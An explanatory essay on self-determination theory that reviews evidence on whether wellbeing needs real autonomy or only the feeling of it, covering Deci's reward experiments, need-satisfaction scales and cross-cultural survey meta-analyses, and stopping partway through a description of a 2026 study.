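# Self-determination theory and whether human wellbeing needs real autonomy or only the feeling of it

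## What self-determination theory means by autonomy

Self-determination theory (SDT) is a theory of human motivation and wellbeing that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s. Its central claim is that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (closeness to other people). According to the theory, people do well when their lives meet these needs and badly when the needs are blocked. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) counted 16,656 documents up to the end of 2024 that name the theory in the title or abstract, and researchers now apply it in schools, workplaces, clinics and sport. Autonomy is the most distinctive of the three needs and the most ambiguous, because the word can refer to an experience or to a fact about someone's situation.

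The ambiguity matters in a case like this one. A woman lives with a machine designed solely for her good. It screens the job advertisements she sees, prompts the right friends to call on the right evenings, and times its suggestions so that she nearly always chooses the option it has already selected. She doesn't know this. She likes her work and her friends, and feels that she chose them. If people need only the experience of autonomy, she has what she needs, but if they need to actually direct their own lives, she lacks something even though she feels well.

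### Deci's reward experiments

Deci came to autonomy by asking what happens to a person's interest in an activity when someone starts paying them for it. Behaviourism, the dominant school at the time, explained behaviour by external rewards and punishments, which implied that people would do more of the activity while they were paid and then return to their old level. Deci expected them to drop below that level. He drew on Richard de Charms, who in 1968 had distinguished people who feel they are the "origin" of their actions from people who feel like "pawns" of outside forces. Deci reasoned that payment could make people who had felt like origins feel like pawns.

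Deci's 1971 paper, *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, reported two laboratory experiments with 24 students each and a field experiment with eight. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) goes through them step by step. In the first experiment, students spent three sessions fitting three-dimensional puzzle pieces together into given shapes. Partway through each session, the experimenter told the student to do whatever he or she liked and left the room for eight minutes. The room had magazines and more puzzles. An observer secretly timed how long the student kept working on the puzzles, which was Deci's measure of intrinsic motivation, the motivation to do something for its own sake. In the second session, half of the students earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved, and in the third they learned that the money had run out. These students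 then spent much less of their free time on the puzzles than they had in the first session, while the unpaid students showed a smaller drop.

The field experiment took place at a college newspaper, where two teams of four wrote headlines. One team received 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the formerly paid team hardly improved. In the remaining laboratory experiment, Deci gave praise instead of money, and the praised students stayed interested while the control group's interest declined.

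This evidence is thin. Ryan and colleagues concede that the samples were too small, that several results missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and that a leading journal would very likely reject the paper today. The case for the effect depends on later work. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some schoolchildren a "good player award" for drawing, and days afterwards those children drew less in their free time than children who had not been told of any award. In 1996 Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron pooled the literature and called the harm from rewards a myth. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) answered with a pooled analysis of 128 studies. It found the effect again, and the effect was stronger for tangible rewards that people had to earn by doing the task than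 for praise or unexpected gifts. Deci and Ryan were defending their own theory, but a general bias in its favour would not easily explain such a specific pattern.

### Functional significance

In follow-up experiments in 1972, Deci paid some students simply for turning up, and their interest in the puzzles did not fall, so money itself could not explain the earlier loss of interest. Deci proposed that any reward has a controlling aspect (it gets you to do something) and an informational aspect (it tells you how well you are doing), and that its effect depends on which aspect stands out to the recipient. According to SDT, events affect motivation through what they mean to the person, which it calls their functional significance.

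Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found something similar in toddlers of about 20 months, who helped an adult pick up dropped objects nearly nine times out of ten. Some toddlers then got no response, some got warm thanks, and some got a desirable toy cube with the words "for this, you get a cube". When the children could help again later, those who had received the cube helped less than the rest. In other experiments, praise raised intrinsic motivation when experimenters delivered it as information, but not when they delivered it in a controlling manner. The same reasoning extends to deadlines, surveillance and tone of voice.

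If events affect motivation through their meaning, then when the machine steers the woman without her noticing, the steering has no meaning for her and should not affect her motivation. This conclusion is awkward, but it is only an inference. The students in Deci's experiments knew who was paying them and what for, so the reward studies cannot show what hidden control does.

### The three needs

The theory began with autonomy and competence, since both seemed to sustain intrinsic motivation. Researchers added relatedness when they studied activities that are not enjoyable in themselves, such as chores and homework, and saw that people adopt a rule more fully when it comes from someone they feel connected to. In *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022) describe how the theory then expanded from motivation to wellbeing. Researchers kept finding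 that support for the three needs was associated with people's reports of feeling well and full of energy, as well as with better motivation.

Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, define the needs as follows.

- **Autonomy** is the experience of volition and willingness. A person who has it endorses her own actions, thoughts and feelings and finds them authentic.
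- **Competence** is the experience of effectiveness and mastery, which comes from using and extending one's skills.
- **Relatedness** is the experience of warmth, bonding and care, which comes from connecting with other people and mattering to them.

Each need can also be frustrated, which is worse than merely being unsatisfied. A pupil who finds a lesson dull has little autonomy satisfaction, but if she feels that the teacher is forcing her to act against her will, she has autonomy frustration and feels pressure and inner conflict. Frustration rules out satisfaction, but someone can lack satisfaction without being frustrated.

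All three definitions begin with "the experience of". Defining autonomy as an experience departs from ordinary usage, in which an autonomous person is one who does not depend on others. Bradshaw and Ryan's *Autonomy Deeply Considered* lists freedom, independence, free will and individualism among the ideas that people commonly confuse with autonomy.

A man with failing eyesight asks his daughter to manage his money. He trusts her, has thought about it, and would ask her again. He can be fully autonomous in SDT's sense because he is willing, even though he is not independent and relies on her for every payment. He also had few options, because she is the only relative who lives nearby. He has little perceived control, the belief that one's own actions affect outcomes, because what happens to his savings now depends on her. His neighbour, whose eyesight is just as poor, struggles on alone because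 he would be ashamed to ask for help, so he is independent but has little autonomy.

Having options often helps, but choice supports autonomy rather than constituting it. In one experiment, four- to six-year-olds ate more vegetables when they could choose which kind. Perceived control is also distinct from autonomy. In Deci's first experiment, students were paid a dollar a puzzle, so the link between action and outcome could hardly have been clearer, yet that link seemed to spoil their interest. Albert Bandura, whose social-cognitive theory centers on people's belief in their own effectiveness, disagreed with this separation and explicitly denied that autonomy matters in addition to that belief.

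### From pressure to interest

People do most things for reasons other than enjoyment, so a theory that counted only actions done for enjoyment as autonomous would find very little autonomy in adult life. SDT therefore distinguishes a range of motives, which Ryan, Deci and colleagues, in *Building a Science of Motivated Persons*, order by how far the person experiences the cause of the action as her own. The right-hand column illustrates the range with a girl who practises the violin.

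| Type of motivation | Why the person acts | The girl practises because |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | To get a reward or avoid a punishment | her parents will take away her phone if she stops |
| Introjected regulation | To avoid guilt or shame, or to protect self-esteem | she would feel like a failure if she stopped |
| Identified regulation | She accepts that the activity is worthwhile | she wants to play well and knows that scales help |
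| Integrated regulation | The activity fits with her other values and commitments | music is part of the life she wants |
| Intrinsic motivation | The activity is interesting or enjoyable | she likes playing |

In SDT, external and introjected regulation count as controlled motivation, and the other types count as autonomous. Introjection counts as controlled because the girl experiences her guilt as pressure on her, even though it comes from inside her.

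Internalisation is the process of taking on a rule or goal from others and coming to endorse it as one's own. It can be partial. A child who likes her teacher and is good at the work may still do it only to please if she doesn't feel she is doing it willingly. Parents and institutions can encourage internalisation through autonomy support, which means offering choice, giving reasons and taking the other person's view seriously. In one study, two-year-olds whose parents gave more autonomy support became more willing to comply over the next year and a half, while those with controlling parents became less willing. Researchers have found a similar link in prisons, where inmates internalise rules more fully when staff support their autonomy.

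So a value can come entirely from outside and still be autonomous in SDT's sense. Parents and teachers influence people all the time, so the machine's influence alone doesn't show that the woman lacks autonomy. But autonomy support, as SDT describes it, happens openly, and a parent who gives reasons lets the child disagree with them. The woman's case is different because the machine hides its steering and gives her no reasons for it.

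### What counts as a need

In everyday speech a child needs a toy and an adult needs a holiday. SDT reserves the word for something whose satisfaction is "not only conducive to, but essential for" wellbeing, whether or not the person wants it. The authors of the handbook chapter *Basic Psychological Needs Theory* acknowledge that psychologists dispute the existence of such needs far more than biologists dispute physical ones. Vansteenkiste and colleagues set five basic criteria:

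1. A need concerns psychological and not physical functioning.
2. It is essential: satisfaction contributes to growth and wellbeing, and frustration predicts ill-being and psychopathology.
3. It is inherent, a part of human nature that evolved because it brought advantages.
4. It is distinct, with experiences of its own, and does not arise merely because some other need has gone unmet.
5. It is universal: felt satisfaction and felt frustration predict how everyone fares, whatever their culture, their personality or the strength of their desire for the thing.

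Four further criteria follow from these. A need should affect many kinds of outcome, be evident in concrete experiences, lead people to seek out situations that meet it, and help explain why some social settings are better for people than others.

The criteria exclude some candidate needs. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest that a craving for power may be only what people feel when they lack autonomy, in which case it would not qualify. Frank Martela and Ryan studied beneficence, the sense of doing good to others, which had seemed a promising candidate for a fourth need. They concluded that it enhances wellbeing but is not a basic need, because the feeling of having a bad effect on others went together with ill-being but predicted nothing beyond what frustration of the original three needs already predicted.

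In that episode, beneficence failed the test for being "essential," which was whether a feeling improves predictions of how people are doing. That is a statistical test, though the word suggests a need like food or water. The universality criterion also refers to *felt* satisfaction. Neither criterion requires checking whether a person really directs her own life.

### How researchers measure it

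The main questionnaire is the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, whose manual is by Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues (2020). It has 24 statements, eight for each need, of which four concern satisfaction and four frustration. Respondents rate each one from 1 ("not true at all") to 5 ("completely true"). Two of the statements for autonomy satisfaction are:

- "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake."
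- "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want."

And two for autonomy frustration:

- "I feel forced to do many things I wouldn't choose to do."
- "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations."

According to the instructions, the questions are about respondents' actual experiences in their lives. The scale's developers tested it in Peru, China, Belgium and the United States, and found that its scores correlated with wellbeing even among people who said they did not care about these needs.

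Nearly every autonomy item contains the word "feel", and this is deliberate. In *Short Is Beautiful*, a study of an older workplace scale, Eriksson and Boman (2018) stress that the subjective experience is what counts and warn against confusing it with the autonomy that organisational psychologists study, which is a feature of the job. Even so, some items on that older scale come close to describing the job. For instance, a worker could answer "When I am at work, I have to do what I am told" based on the terms of her contract, without considering how she feels.

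Other instruments do concern a person's surroundings. *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* (2024), a systematic review of 31 need scales, separates scales of personal experience from scales of external conditions. For competence at work, an experience item is "I feel I am very good at the things I do at work", and a condition item is "People at work tell me I am good at what I do". Answers to the two can differ, since some people feel incapable even when their colleagues encourage them. But the condition items are also self-reports, and they cover only what the respondent can see. If her colleagues were lying to be kind, she would still truthfully agree that they tell her she is good.

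The woman with the machine would answer honestly and score near the top for autonomy, because she feels a sense of choice and her decisions seem to her to reflect what she wants.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

Self-determination theorists often write that people need autonomy, or that it is essential. These statements can mean three different things, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

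The *predictive* claim is that people who feel more autonomous tend to have higher wellbeing. Surveys can establish this. Researchers usually report the result as a correlation, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one) when two things rise together. Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues cite benchmarks under which 0.10 is small, 0.20 medium and 0.30 large. Even 0.30 leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in wellbeing unexplained. They also caution that shared methods and overlapping content can affect the figures. The same person usually fills in both questionnaires in the same mood, and an autonomy item such as "I feel I have been doing what really interests me" is already close to describing a good life.

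The *causal* claim is that raising someone's felt autonomy raises her wellbeing. A correlation cannot show this, since cheerful people may feel freer, and money or health may improve both. The best evidence would come from an experiment that changes felt autonomy while holding other things constant, but this is hard to arrange. Howard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which students learned to look for ways to satisfy their needs in daily life. The results for wellbeing were encouraging, but the course covered the basic needs together, so a benefit would not show what autonomy contributed.

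The *strict* claim is that wellbeing cannot be high without felt autonomy, whatever else a person has. This is stronger than saying that felt autonomy improves wellbeing. Exercise improves health, but some people who never exercise are healthy because other things make up for it. The strict claim treats felt autonomy more like oxygen, which nothing can replace. If that claim is true, a chart of people's felt autonomy against their wellbeing should have an empty corner where autonomy is low and wellbeing is high. Researchers have begun to test SDT's needs for this pattern, using a technique called necessary condition analysis.

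The comparison with food and water suggests that wellbeing strictly requires autonomy. Most of the studies that the theory's founders cite in support of this claim test whether autonomy predicts wellbeing. The difference would matter a lot for an AI that cared only about human welfare. It could trade people's autonomy for comfort, health or company if autonomy were one cause of wellbeing among several, but no such trade would work if wellbeing strictly required it.

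### Felt and actual autonomy

Even the strict claim, as SDT's researchers test it, is about a feeling. *Felt autonomy* is a person's experience that her actions are willing and her own. *Actual autonomy* is the fact that her own reasons and choices direct what she does and what happens to her, without deception or hidden steering. The two mostly go together in ordinary life, because people notice orders, threats and bribes, but a person can have either without the other. A lawyer with ample savings, whom nobody would stop from resigning, may still feel obliged to do everything she does at work. The woman with the machine has felt autonomy without actual autonomy, and hers is *simulated autonomy* because the machine produces the feeling on purpose.

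Ryan and Deci, who founded SDT, and their colleagues write that autonomy is "more than merely a subjective phenomenon", a way of functioning that also shows in behaviour, physiology and brain activity. Following de Charms, they hold that people can directly sense when they are the origin of their actions, and they reject the view that this sense is an illusion. If they are right, autonomy may be hard to simulate, because people would detect the difference. Yet behaviour, physiology and brain activity are still facts about the person. Even if a brain scan showed that someone engaged wholeheartedly with her work, it could not show who chose which job advertisements she saw.

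The founders have a better argument, based on awareness. They say a fully autonomous person acts with awareness and makes informed choices about her own values. Someone who does not know her choices are being steered lacks some of the relevant information, so by this definition she may not be autonomous at all. But the questionnaires cannot distinguish her from someone who is informed, and Bradshaw and Ryan accept that a few self-report items do not capture everything the theory means by autonomy. If someone showed the woman the machine's records, she would probably give different answers, even though her job, her friends and her evenings would be the same the next morning.

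## Surveys of autonomy and wellbeing across countries

According to SDT, felt autonomy matters to everyone's wellbeing, in every culture. Since the 1990s, some cultural psychologists have objected that this mistakes a Western ideal for a fact of human nature. Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued in 1991 that many people in Asia see themselves mainly through their relationships and their place in a group, while Americans tend to see themselves as separate individuals. If Markus and Kitayama are right, a Korean daughter who joins the family business because her parents expect it may be living well by her culture's standards, and asking how free she feels could miss what her wellbeing depends on.

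Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth*, describe four positions in this dispute, each of which predicts a different pattern in survey data:

- Strict universalists expect the link between felt autonomy and wellbeing to be equally strong everywhere.
- Strict relativists expect to find a link only in cultures that prize autonomy.
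- On the "cultural matching" view, the link exists everywhere but is strongest in individualist cultures.
- On the "compensatory" view, the link exists everywhere but is strongest where people seldom get autonomy, much as a meal means more to someone who is hungry.

Self-determination theorists reply that the critics have confused autonomy with independence. *Being as Having, Loving, and Doing* argues that people can act autonomously for the good of a group if they endorse what the group does and their own membership in it. It also argues that people in collectivist cultures are more willing to endorse a choice that a trusted member of their own group made for them. This bears on the experiments in which mothers chose for their children. On this view, the Korean daughter is autonomous if she believes in the family business, but not if she gives in to avoid a quarrel. Because the reply lets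 the theory account for people who are obedient but contented, it needs evidence of its own. Researchers have to measure endorsement separately from individualism and test which is associated with wellbeing.

### Separating autonomy from individualism

Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and colleagues surveyed 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States in 2003. They presented participants with individualist and collectivist cultural practices and asked why they would follow them. The possible answers covered the range of motives in self-determination theory, from outside pressure to personal conviction. In all four countries, people who followed their culture's practices out of conviction reported higher wellbeing than those who did so because of social pressure.

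So a convinced collectivist can score high on autonomy, and the score still correlates with wellbeing. But with an average of only 140 people per country, the researchers could have missed a fair-sized difference between, say, Turkey and the United States.

In 2015 Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues, who developed SDT's main questionnaire, asked whether autonomy benefits even people who don't value it. If autonomy were only a preference, these people should gain little from having it. The first study covered 685 adolescents in Belgium and China, and the second covered 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, with an average age of 20. Participants reported how far their lives satisfied each need and how much they valued it or wanted more of it. Felt autonomy predicted wellbeing about equally well in each country, and about as well among people who gave it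 little importance as among those who valued it more.

This is the most direct evidence that autonomy is a need in SDT's sense and not just something some people like. But people may not know how much they want autonomy, especially if they have never gone without it. Chen and colleagues were also looking for an interaction (a link whose strength varies from person to person), which takes far more data to detect than the link itself, so their failure to find one is only moderately strong evidence that none exists.

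*Need Satisfaction and Well-Being* (Church, Katigbak, Ching and a dozen co-authors, 2013) compared college students from four Asian countries (China, Japan, Malaysia and the Philippines) with students from Mexico, Venezuela, Australia and the United States. The students rated how well their roles in life met SDT's three needs and two others, self-actualisation and pleasure. The Asian students reported less autonomy on average than the others, but need satisfaction predicted overall wellbeing to a similar degree in all eight countries.

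That result is for the needs taken together. The results for autonomy alone were less favourable to the theory. Yu and colleagues, who later pooled the research on autonomy and happiness, mention Church's data among the occasional results that did not support it.

### Pooling the studies

The meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues (2018) covered 12,906 participants in 36 samples, 22 from the United States and 14 from East Asia, mostly mainland China. The average correlation between felt autonomy and subjective wellbeing was 0.46, which Yu and colleagues call moderate. It was 0.48 in the American samples and 0.43 in the East Asian ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Autonomy correlated more closely with life satisfaction (0.49) than with pleasant feelings (0.39).

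Yu and colleagues calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a medium or large difference between the two regions, but had only a 41% chance of detecting a small one, which they defined as 0.08. Relativists who think autonomy does nothing for East Asians would have expected a large difference, so the result is strong evidence against their view. It is much less informative about whether the link is slightly weaker in East Asia.

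Vite and colleagues turned to schoolchildren and teenagers, and included studies from any country. Across 74 studies, the average correlation between felt autonomy and wellbeing was 0.37. This time the regions did differ:

| Region | Correlation with wellbeing | Correlation with ill-being |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 0.45 | −0.26 |
| Southern Europe | 0.44 | −0.20 |
| Western Europe | 0.40 | −0.20 |
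| Middle East | 0.37 | too few studies |
| Northern Europe | 0.35 | −0.23 |
| United States and Canada | 0.27 | −0.40 |

The left-hand column supports the compensatory view. Vite and colleagues suggest that autonomy receives less consistent attention in East Asian cultures, so young people there are more sensitive to it when they get it. When they scored each country for individualism, they likewise found that the link was weaker in more individualist countries.

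However, the right-hand column does not fit the idea that autonomy matters most to people who seldom have it. The link between autonomy and lower depression, anxiety and stress was strongest in the United States and Canada, but that idea predicts it would be strongest among East Asian teenagers. Vite and colleagues had not expected this, and can only guess that it may have something to do with recent American efforts to improve access to mental health care.

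Comparison with the earlier meta-analysis raises another doubt about the regional gap that Vite and colleagues found. The East Asian figures are almost the same in both, at 0.43 and 0.45, but the American figure is 0.48 among Yu's mostly college-age participants and 0.27 among Vite's schoolchildren and teenagers. The gap may therefore have less to do with East Asia than with something unusual about 13 North American studies. Those studies may have leaned towards sport, which alone would have lowered their average, because the link was weaker in studies of young athletes (0.29) than in studies of school life (0.40). Vite and colleagues tested region and setting in separate models, so their analysis does not rule this out.

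Vite and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results. Only four of their 90 reports were unpublished. The true correlations are probably somewhat smaller than the reported ones.

### Sixty-six countries

A meta-analysis can only cover countries that researchers have already studied. Frank Martela, Mohsen Joshanloo and Kuba Krys avoided this limit in 2026 by using the World Values Survey, in which people all over the world answer the same questions. Aalto University's *Having autonomy in your life is more important in wealthier countries* describes the study, which used interviews with nearly 100,000 people in 66 countries between 2017 and 2023. The study measured autonomy with a single question about how much freedom of choice and control people feel they have over the way their lives turn out. It measured wellbeing with two questions,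 one about happiness and one about life satisfaction.

People who felt freer were happier and more satisfied with their lives in nearly every country surveyed. Particle.news' short summary of the results, *Global Study Finds Autonomy Tied to Happiness Worldwide*, lists the exceptions. The researchers found no significant link between autonomy and happiness in Nigeria or Lebanon, or between autonomy and life satisfaction in Iraq.

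These exceptions deserve some weight, because the correlations in these cases were probably close to zero. The survey averaged about 1,500 people per country, and in a sample of that size even a correlation of 0.06 would usually be statistically significant. But no country was an exception on both measures. Iraqis who felt freer were happier, for example, though no more satisfied with their lives. If autonomy did not matter in a culture, it would be odd for it to be linked to one kind of wellbeing and not the other. A few exceptions are also unsurprising among 132 tests.

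The main finding was that the link between autonomy and happiness was stronger in richer and more individualist countries. Particle.news reports that national wealth accounted for about a third of the differences between countries in the strength of this link. Martela interprets the finding to mean that both sides of the old dispute are right, because autonomy matters everywhere but matters more in places like the Nordic countries than in poor countries where other things are more pressing.

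### Why the two comparisons disagree

Vite and colleagues found a stronger link between autonomy and wellbeing in collectivist countries, while Martela, Joshanloo and Krys found a stronger link in individualist ones. The two studies differ in nearly every way that could affect their results.

| | Vite and colleagues | Martela, Joshanloo and Krys |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Schoolchildren and teenagers | Adults |
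| Measure of autonomy | SDT questionnaires with several items | One question about freedom of choice and control |
| Measure of wellbeing | Feelings, life satisfaction, vitality and others | Happiness and life satisfaction |
| Measure of culture | Hofstede's individualism score | Global Collectivism Index |
| Coverage | Mostly North America, Europe and China | 66 countries, including Nigeria, Iraq and Lebanon |
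| Control for national wealth | No | Yes, but wealth and individualism overlap heavily |
| Where the link is stronger | Collectivist countries | Rich, individualist countries |

Who was studied may be the most important of these differences. In Vite's data, "collectivist" mostly means Chinese, because 73% of the Asian research came from China and there was too little from Africa or Latin America to analyse. Nearly all these children lived in rich or middle-income countries and went to school. In the World Values Survey, many of the most collectivist countries are also among the poorest. Both findings could therefore be true if collectivism leaves the link intact or even strengthens it, while poverty weakens it.

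Poverty could weaken the correlation between autonomy and wellbeing even if autonomy did poor people just as much good. Suppose that feeling free adds one point to life satisfaction in both Norway and Nigeria. In Nigeria, satisfaction also varies widely with hunger, illness and insecurity, so that one point accounts for a smaller share of the variation and the correlation is lower. In a 2011 study of 123 countries, Louis Tay and Ed Diener found that people's evaluations of their lives depended most on basic needs such as food and shelter. Martela advises very poor countries to raise incomes first, which may be sound, but a weaker correlation does not by itself show that autonomy does poor people less good.

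The results may also depend on question wording. SDT's questionnaires measure whether people feel that their actions are their own. The World Values Survey question covers freedom and control over how life turns out, which mixes felt autonomy with perceived control. A farmer who works his land willingly but depends on the rain might score high on the questionnaires and low on the survey question. Vite and colleagues cite a 1999 study of 39 countries by Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues, which also used a question about freedom and also found a stronger link with life satisfaction in individualist countries. Studies that used SDT's scales, such as those by Chen and Yu, mostly found no difference between cultures.

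Measures of individualism also aren't interchangeable. According to Aalto University, Martela's team avoided the usual scores because some include items such as good physical working conditions, which have little to do with collectivism. The Global Collectivism Index instead measures behaviour, such as how many people share households and transport. But people in poor countries also share homes and vehicles because they can't afford their own, so this index may be even harder to separate from wealth.

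Age is a weaker explanation. Vite and colleagues suggest that culture may shape people more strongly while they are growing up, but in their data the link was about the same for primary school children as for teenagers.

The best way to decide between the compensatory view and the cultural matching view would be to give SDT's full questionnaire to adults and teenagers in the same countries, including poor individualist countries and rich collectivist ones. Until someone does this, neither view is well supported.

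### Whether there can be too much autonomy

If autonomy is good for people, more of it might always be better, or the benefit might stop at some point. The most relevant evidence comes from *What Is More Important for National Well-Being* (Fischer and Boer, 2011), which combined published studies covering 420,599 people in 63 societies. It used questionnaires on psychological distress, anxiety and burnout. Other researchers had mostly asked about happiness, and critics had pointed out that emphasizing positive feelings is itself rather Western.

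For each country, Fischer and Boer combined several existing scores of how individualist its culture is. People in more individualist countries reported less distress and anxiety, even after the researchers allowed for national wealth. Wealth had no reliable effect on either once they allowed for individualism.

Greater individualism went with more distress among the more collectivist societies but with less among the more individualist European countries, where the improvement levelled off at the individualist extreme. Fischer and Boer found some sign that anxiety at the time of the survey rose again in the most individualist countries, but only in their more complicated models. They found no such reversal in people's general tendency to be anxious. They write that too much autonomy may not be beneficial, but also that their anxiety results give little overall support to the idea that freedom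 becomes a burden.

Fischer and Boer did not ask participants about felt autonomy, although the word "autonomy" appears in their paper's subtitle. They matched each country's average distress to its score for individualism, so the levelling off applies to cultures rather than individuals. An extremely individualist society might leave many of its members lonely, in which case the missing benefit would reflect a lack of relatedness. People in such a society also may not feel especially free. To find out whether a person can have too much felt autonomy, researchers would have to follow the wellbeing of individuals who report the highest levels of it.

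### Competence and relatedness

Autonomy is one need out of three, and most of the research so far leaves open how it compares with the others. Martela, Lehmus-Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe*, used a survey of 48,550 people in 27 European countries that had questions on all of them. They report these correlations for Europe as a whole:

| | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness |
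|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Meaning in life | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Symptoms of depression | −0.23 | −0.39 | −0.32 |

Satisfaction of each need was associated with higher wellbeing and fewer symptoms of depression in all 27 countries. But of the needs, autonomy had the weakest link with every outcome except meaning.

Autonomy had the weakest correlation with happiness of the three needs, partly because the survey measured it badly. It had only two questions on autonomy, one about making time for things you really want to do and one about being free to decide how to live. A busy mother might answer no to the first and yes to the second. The reliability of the two questions together was 0.36, compared with 0.47 for competence and 0.54 for relatedness. Researchers usually hope for at least 0.70. Poor measurement weakens correlations,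 and a standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the reliability. This raises the correlations with happiness to about 0.45 for autonomy, 0.63 for competence and 0.53 for relatedness, which still leaves autonomy with the weakest.

Martela and colleagues got a different ranking when they put all three needs into one model, which estimates what each contributes when the others stay the same. In that model, autonomy had the strongest association with happiness, life satisfaction and depression, but the team urges considerable caution because the model fitted the data poorly. Chen's second study gives better support for a separate contribution from autonomy, since each need predicted wellbeing even after the researchers controlled for the other two.

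Autonomy probably contributes to wellbeing independently of competence and relatedness, but these surveys give no reason to rank it above them. An AI that cared only about welfare and had only these figures would give at least as much weight to whether people felt capable and had friends as to their autonomy.

### What the answers can be compared for

All of these findings rest on people's ratings of themselves, which may not mean the same thing in every country. When a questionnaire has several items per topic, researchers can partly check this by testing whether the items are related to one another in the same way in each country, and whether people with the same underlying level of satisfaction give the same answers. Martela and colleagues found that their European data roughly passed the first check and failed the second. If, for example, "completely" sounds more extreme in Polish than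 in Portuguese, average scores can't show that the Portuguese feel freer than the Poles. Researchers can still reasonably compare how closely freedom and happiness are related within each country, which is what the dispute is about.

Single questions do not allow this check, because there are no other items to compare the answers with. This seriously limits the 66-country study. If interviewers in Nigeria used a translation that many people found confusing, the answers would be partly random and the correlation would shrink, even if autonomy mattered as much there as anywhere else. Researchers could not tell from the scores alone whether Nigeria was a real exception.

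People also differ in how they use rating scales. Someone who tends to agree with questionnaire statements will agree both that she feels free and that she is happy, which produces a correlation even if neither feeling affects the other. Vite's average correlations are somewhat consistent with this. Autonomy satisfaction correlated at 0.37 with wellbeing, and autonomy frustration at 0.34 with ill-being, but the correlations of satisfaction with ill-being and frustration with wellbeing were both weaker, at −0.25. Vite and colleagues take this as support for SDT's view that satisfaction and frustration are separate processes, but a habit of agreeing would have the same effect because it strengthens positive correlations and pulls negative ones towards zero.

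In East Asia, the bias may instead make the link between autonomy and wellbeing look weaker than it is. Church and colleagues found that their Asian students scored lower partly because of dialecticism, a way of thinking that accepts contradiction. A student who sees some truth in both "I am free" and "I am not free" will choose answers near the middle of the scale. When many people do this, their answers vary less, which may lower the correlations.

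### Universal without being uniform

Many self-determination theorists now describe their position as "universality without uniformity", meaning that autonomy benefits people everywhere but the size of the benefit varies. In *Need-support facilitates well-being across cultural, economic, and political contexts*, King, Haw and Wang (2024) tested this position against two rival views, using a survey of 535,512 fifteen-year-olds in 70 countries that ranged from full democracies to authoritarian regimes. The pupils rated their language teachers on three statements, one for each need. The autonomy statement was "The teacher listened to my view on how to do things".

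King and colleagues set out in advance which results would favour each position. A link between teachers' support and pupils' wellbeing that had the same strength everywhere would favour the absolutists, one that was positive in some places and absent or negative in others would favour the relativists, and one that was positive everywhere but varied in strength would favour the universalists. They found that support generally went with better wellbeing, to differing degrees, and concluded in favour of universalism, despite what they call minor deviations in a few cultural groups. Because they combined the three statements into one score, a pupil whose teacher was kind and encouraging but never asked for her opinion could still have contributed to the result.

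By the same standard, Nigeria, Lebanon and Iraq would count as evidence for relativism, because the relevant link was absent there. Universalists can answer that imperfect surveys would be expected to produce three failures in 132 tests, and they are probably right. But they should say how many failures would change their minds. If they treat every strong link as confirming the theory and every missing one as a measurement problem, no survey result could count against their claim of universality.

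In nearly every country researchers have studied, including many whose cultures do not prize individual choice, people who feel more autonomous tend to report higher wellbeing. This is good evidence for a modest version of the claim that autonomy matters across cultures, and it makes the strict relativist view, that autonomy matters only in cultures that value it, very hard to maintain.

Correlations like these cannot establish the causal claim or the strict one, however many countries they come from. Even a positive correlation in all 66 countries would not have shown whether some people do well while feeling they have little say over their lives, or how many do.

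## Whether autonomy matters beyond feeling good

Researchers who connect felt autonomy with wellbeing often lump together affect (people's pleasant and unpleasant feelings) and life satisfaction (their overall judgement of how their lives are going). This leaves open why autonomy matters. Most people dislike being pushed around, so autonomy might do them good only by making them feel better. If so, anything else that felt equally good would serve just as well.

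Suppose a hospital stops letting a nurse choose her shifts but gives her longer holidays, and after a month she is as cheerful as before. If her welfare consists of her feelings, she is no worse off. But she may still mind that someone else decides when she works, and rate her life as a whole a little lower.

### Two measures of welfare

*Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025), a post on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, traces the practice of measuring welfare by the balance of good and bad feelings to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. A life-satisfaction question lets respondents decide what counts.

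Measures of feelings and life satisfaction overlap only partly. An earlier Replication Index post, *Homo Hedonimus* (2022), puts their correlation at about 0.6, or 0.5 in Asian cultures, which means that feelings account for roughly a quarter to a third of the differences in people's life satisfaction. Studies had already suggested other factors that might explain some of the rest, including "environmental mastery", a sense of being able to manage one's surroundings.

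An AI designed only to promote welfare would treat the nurse differently depending on how it measured welfare. If it aimed at good feelings, it would give her back her choice of shifts only if nothing else improved her mood as much. If it aimed at life satisfaction, and if feeling autonomous raises life satisfaction independently of mood, it would have a further reason to make her feel free.

### Autonomy with feelings held constant

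In *Beyond Hedonism*, Jason Payne and Schimmack (2026) tested whether felt autonomy has this separate link. In 2022, they used the online research platform Prolific to survey 496 adults, about half Canadian and half British, and then a second group of 749 adults in the UK. Participants thought back over the past four weeks and rated their life satisfaction, their positive and negative feelings, and how well their lives met SDT's three needs.

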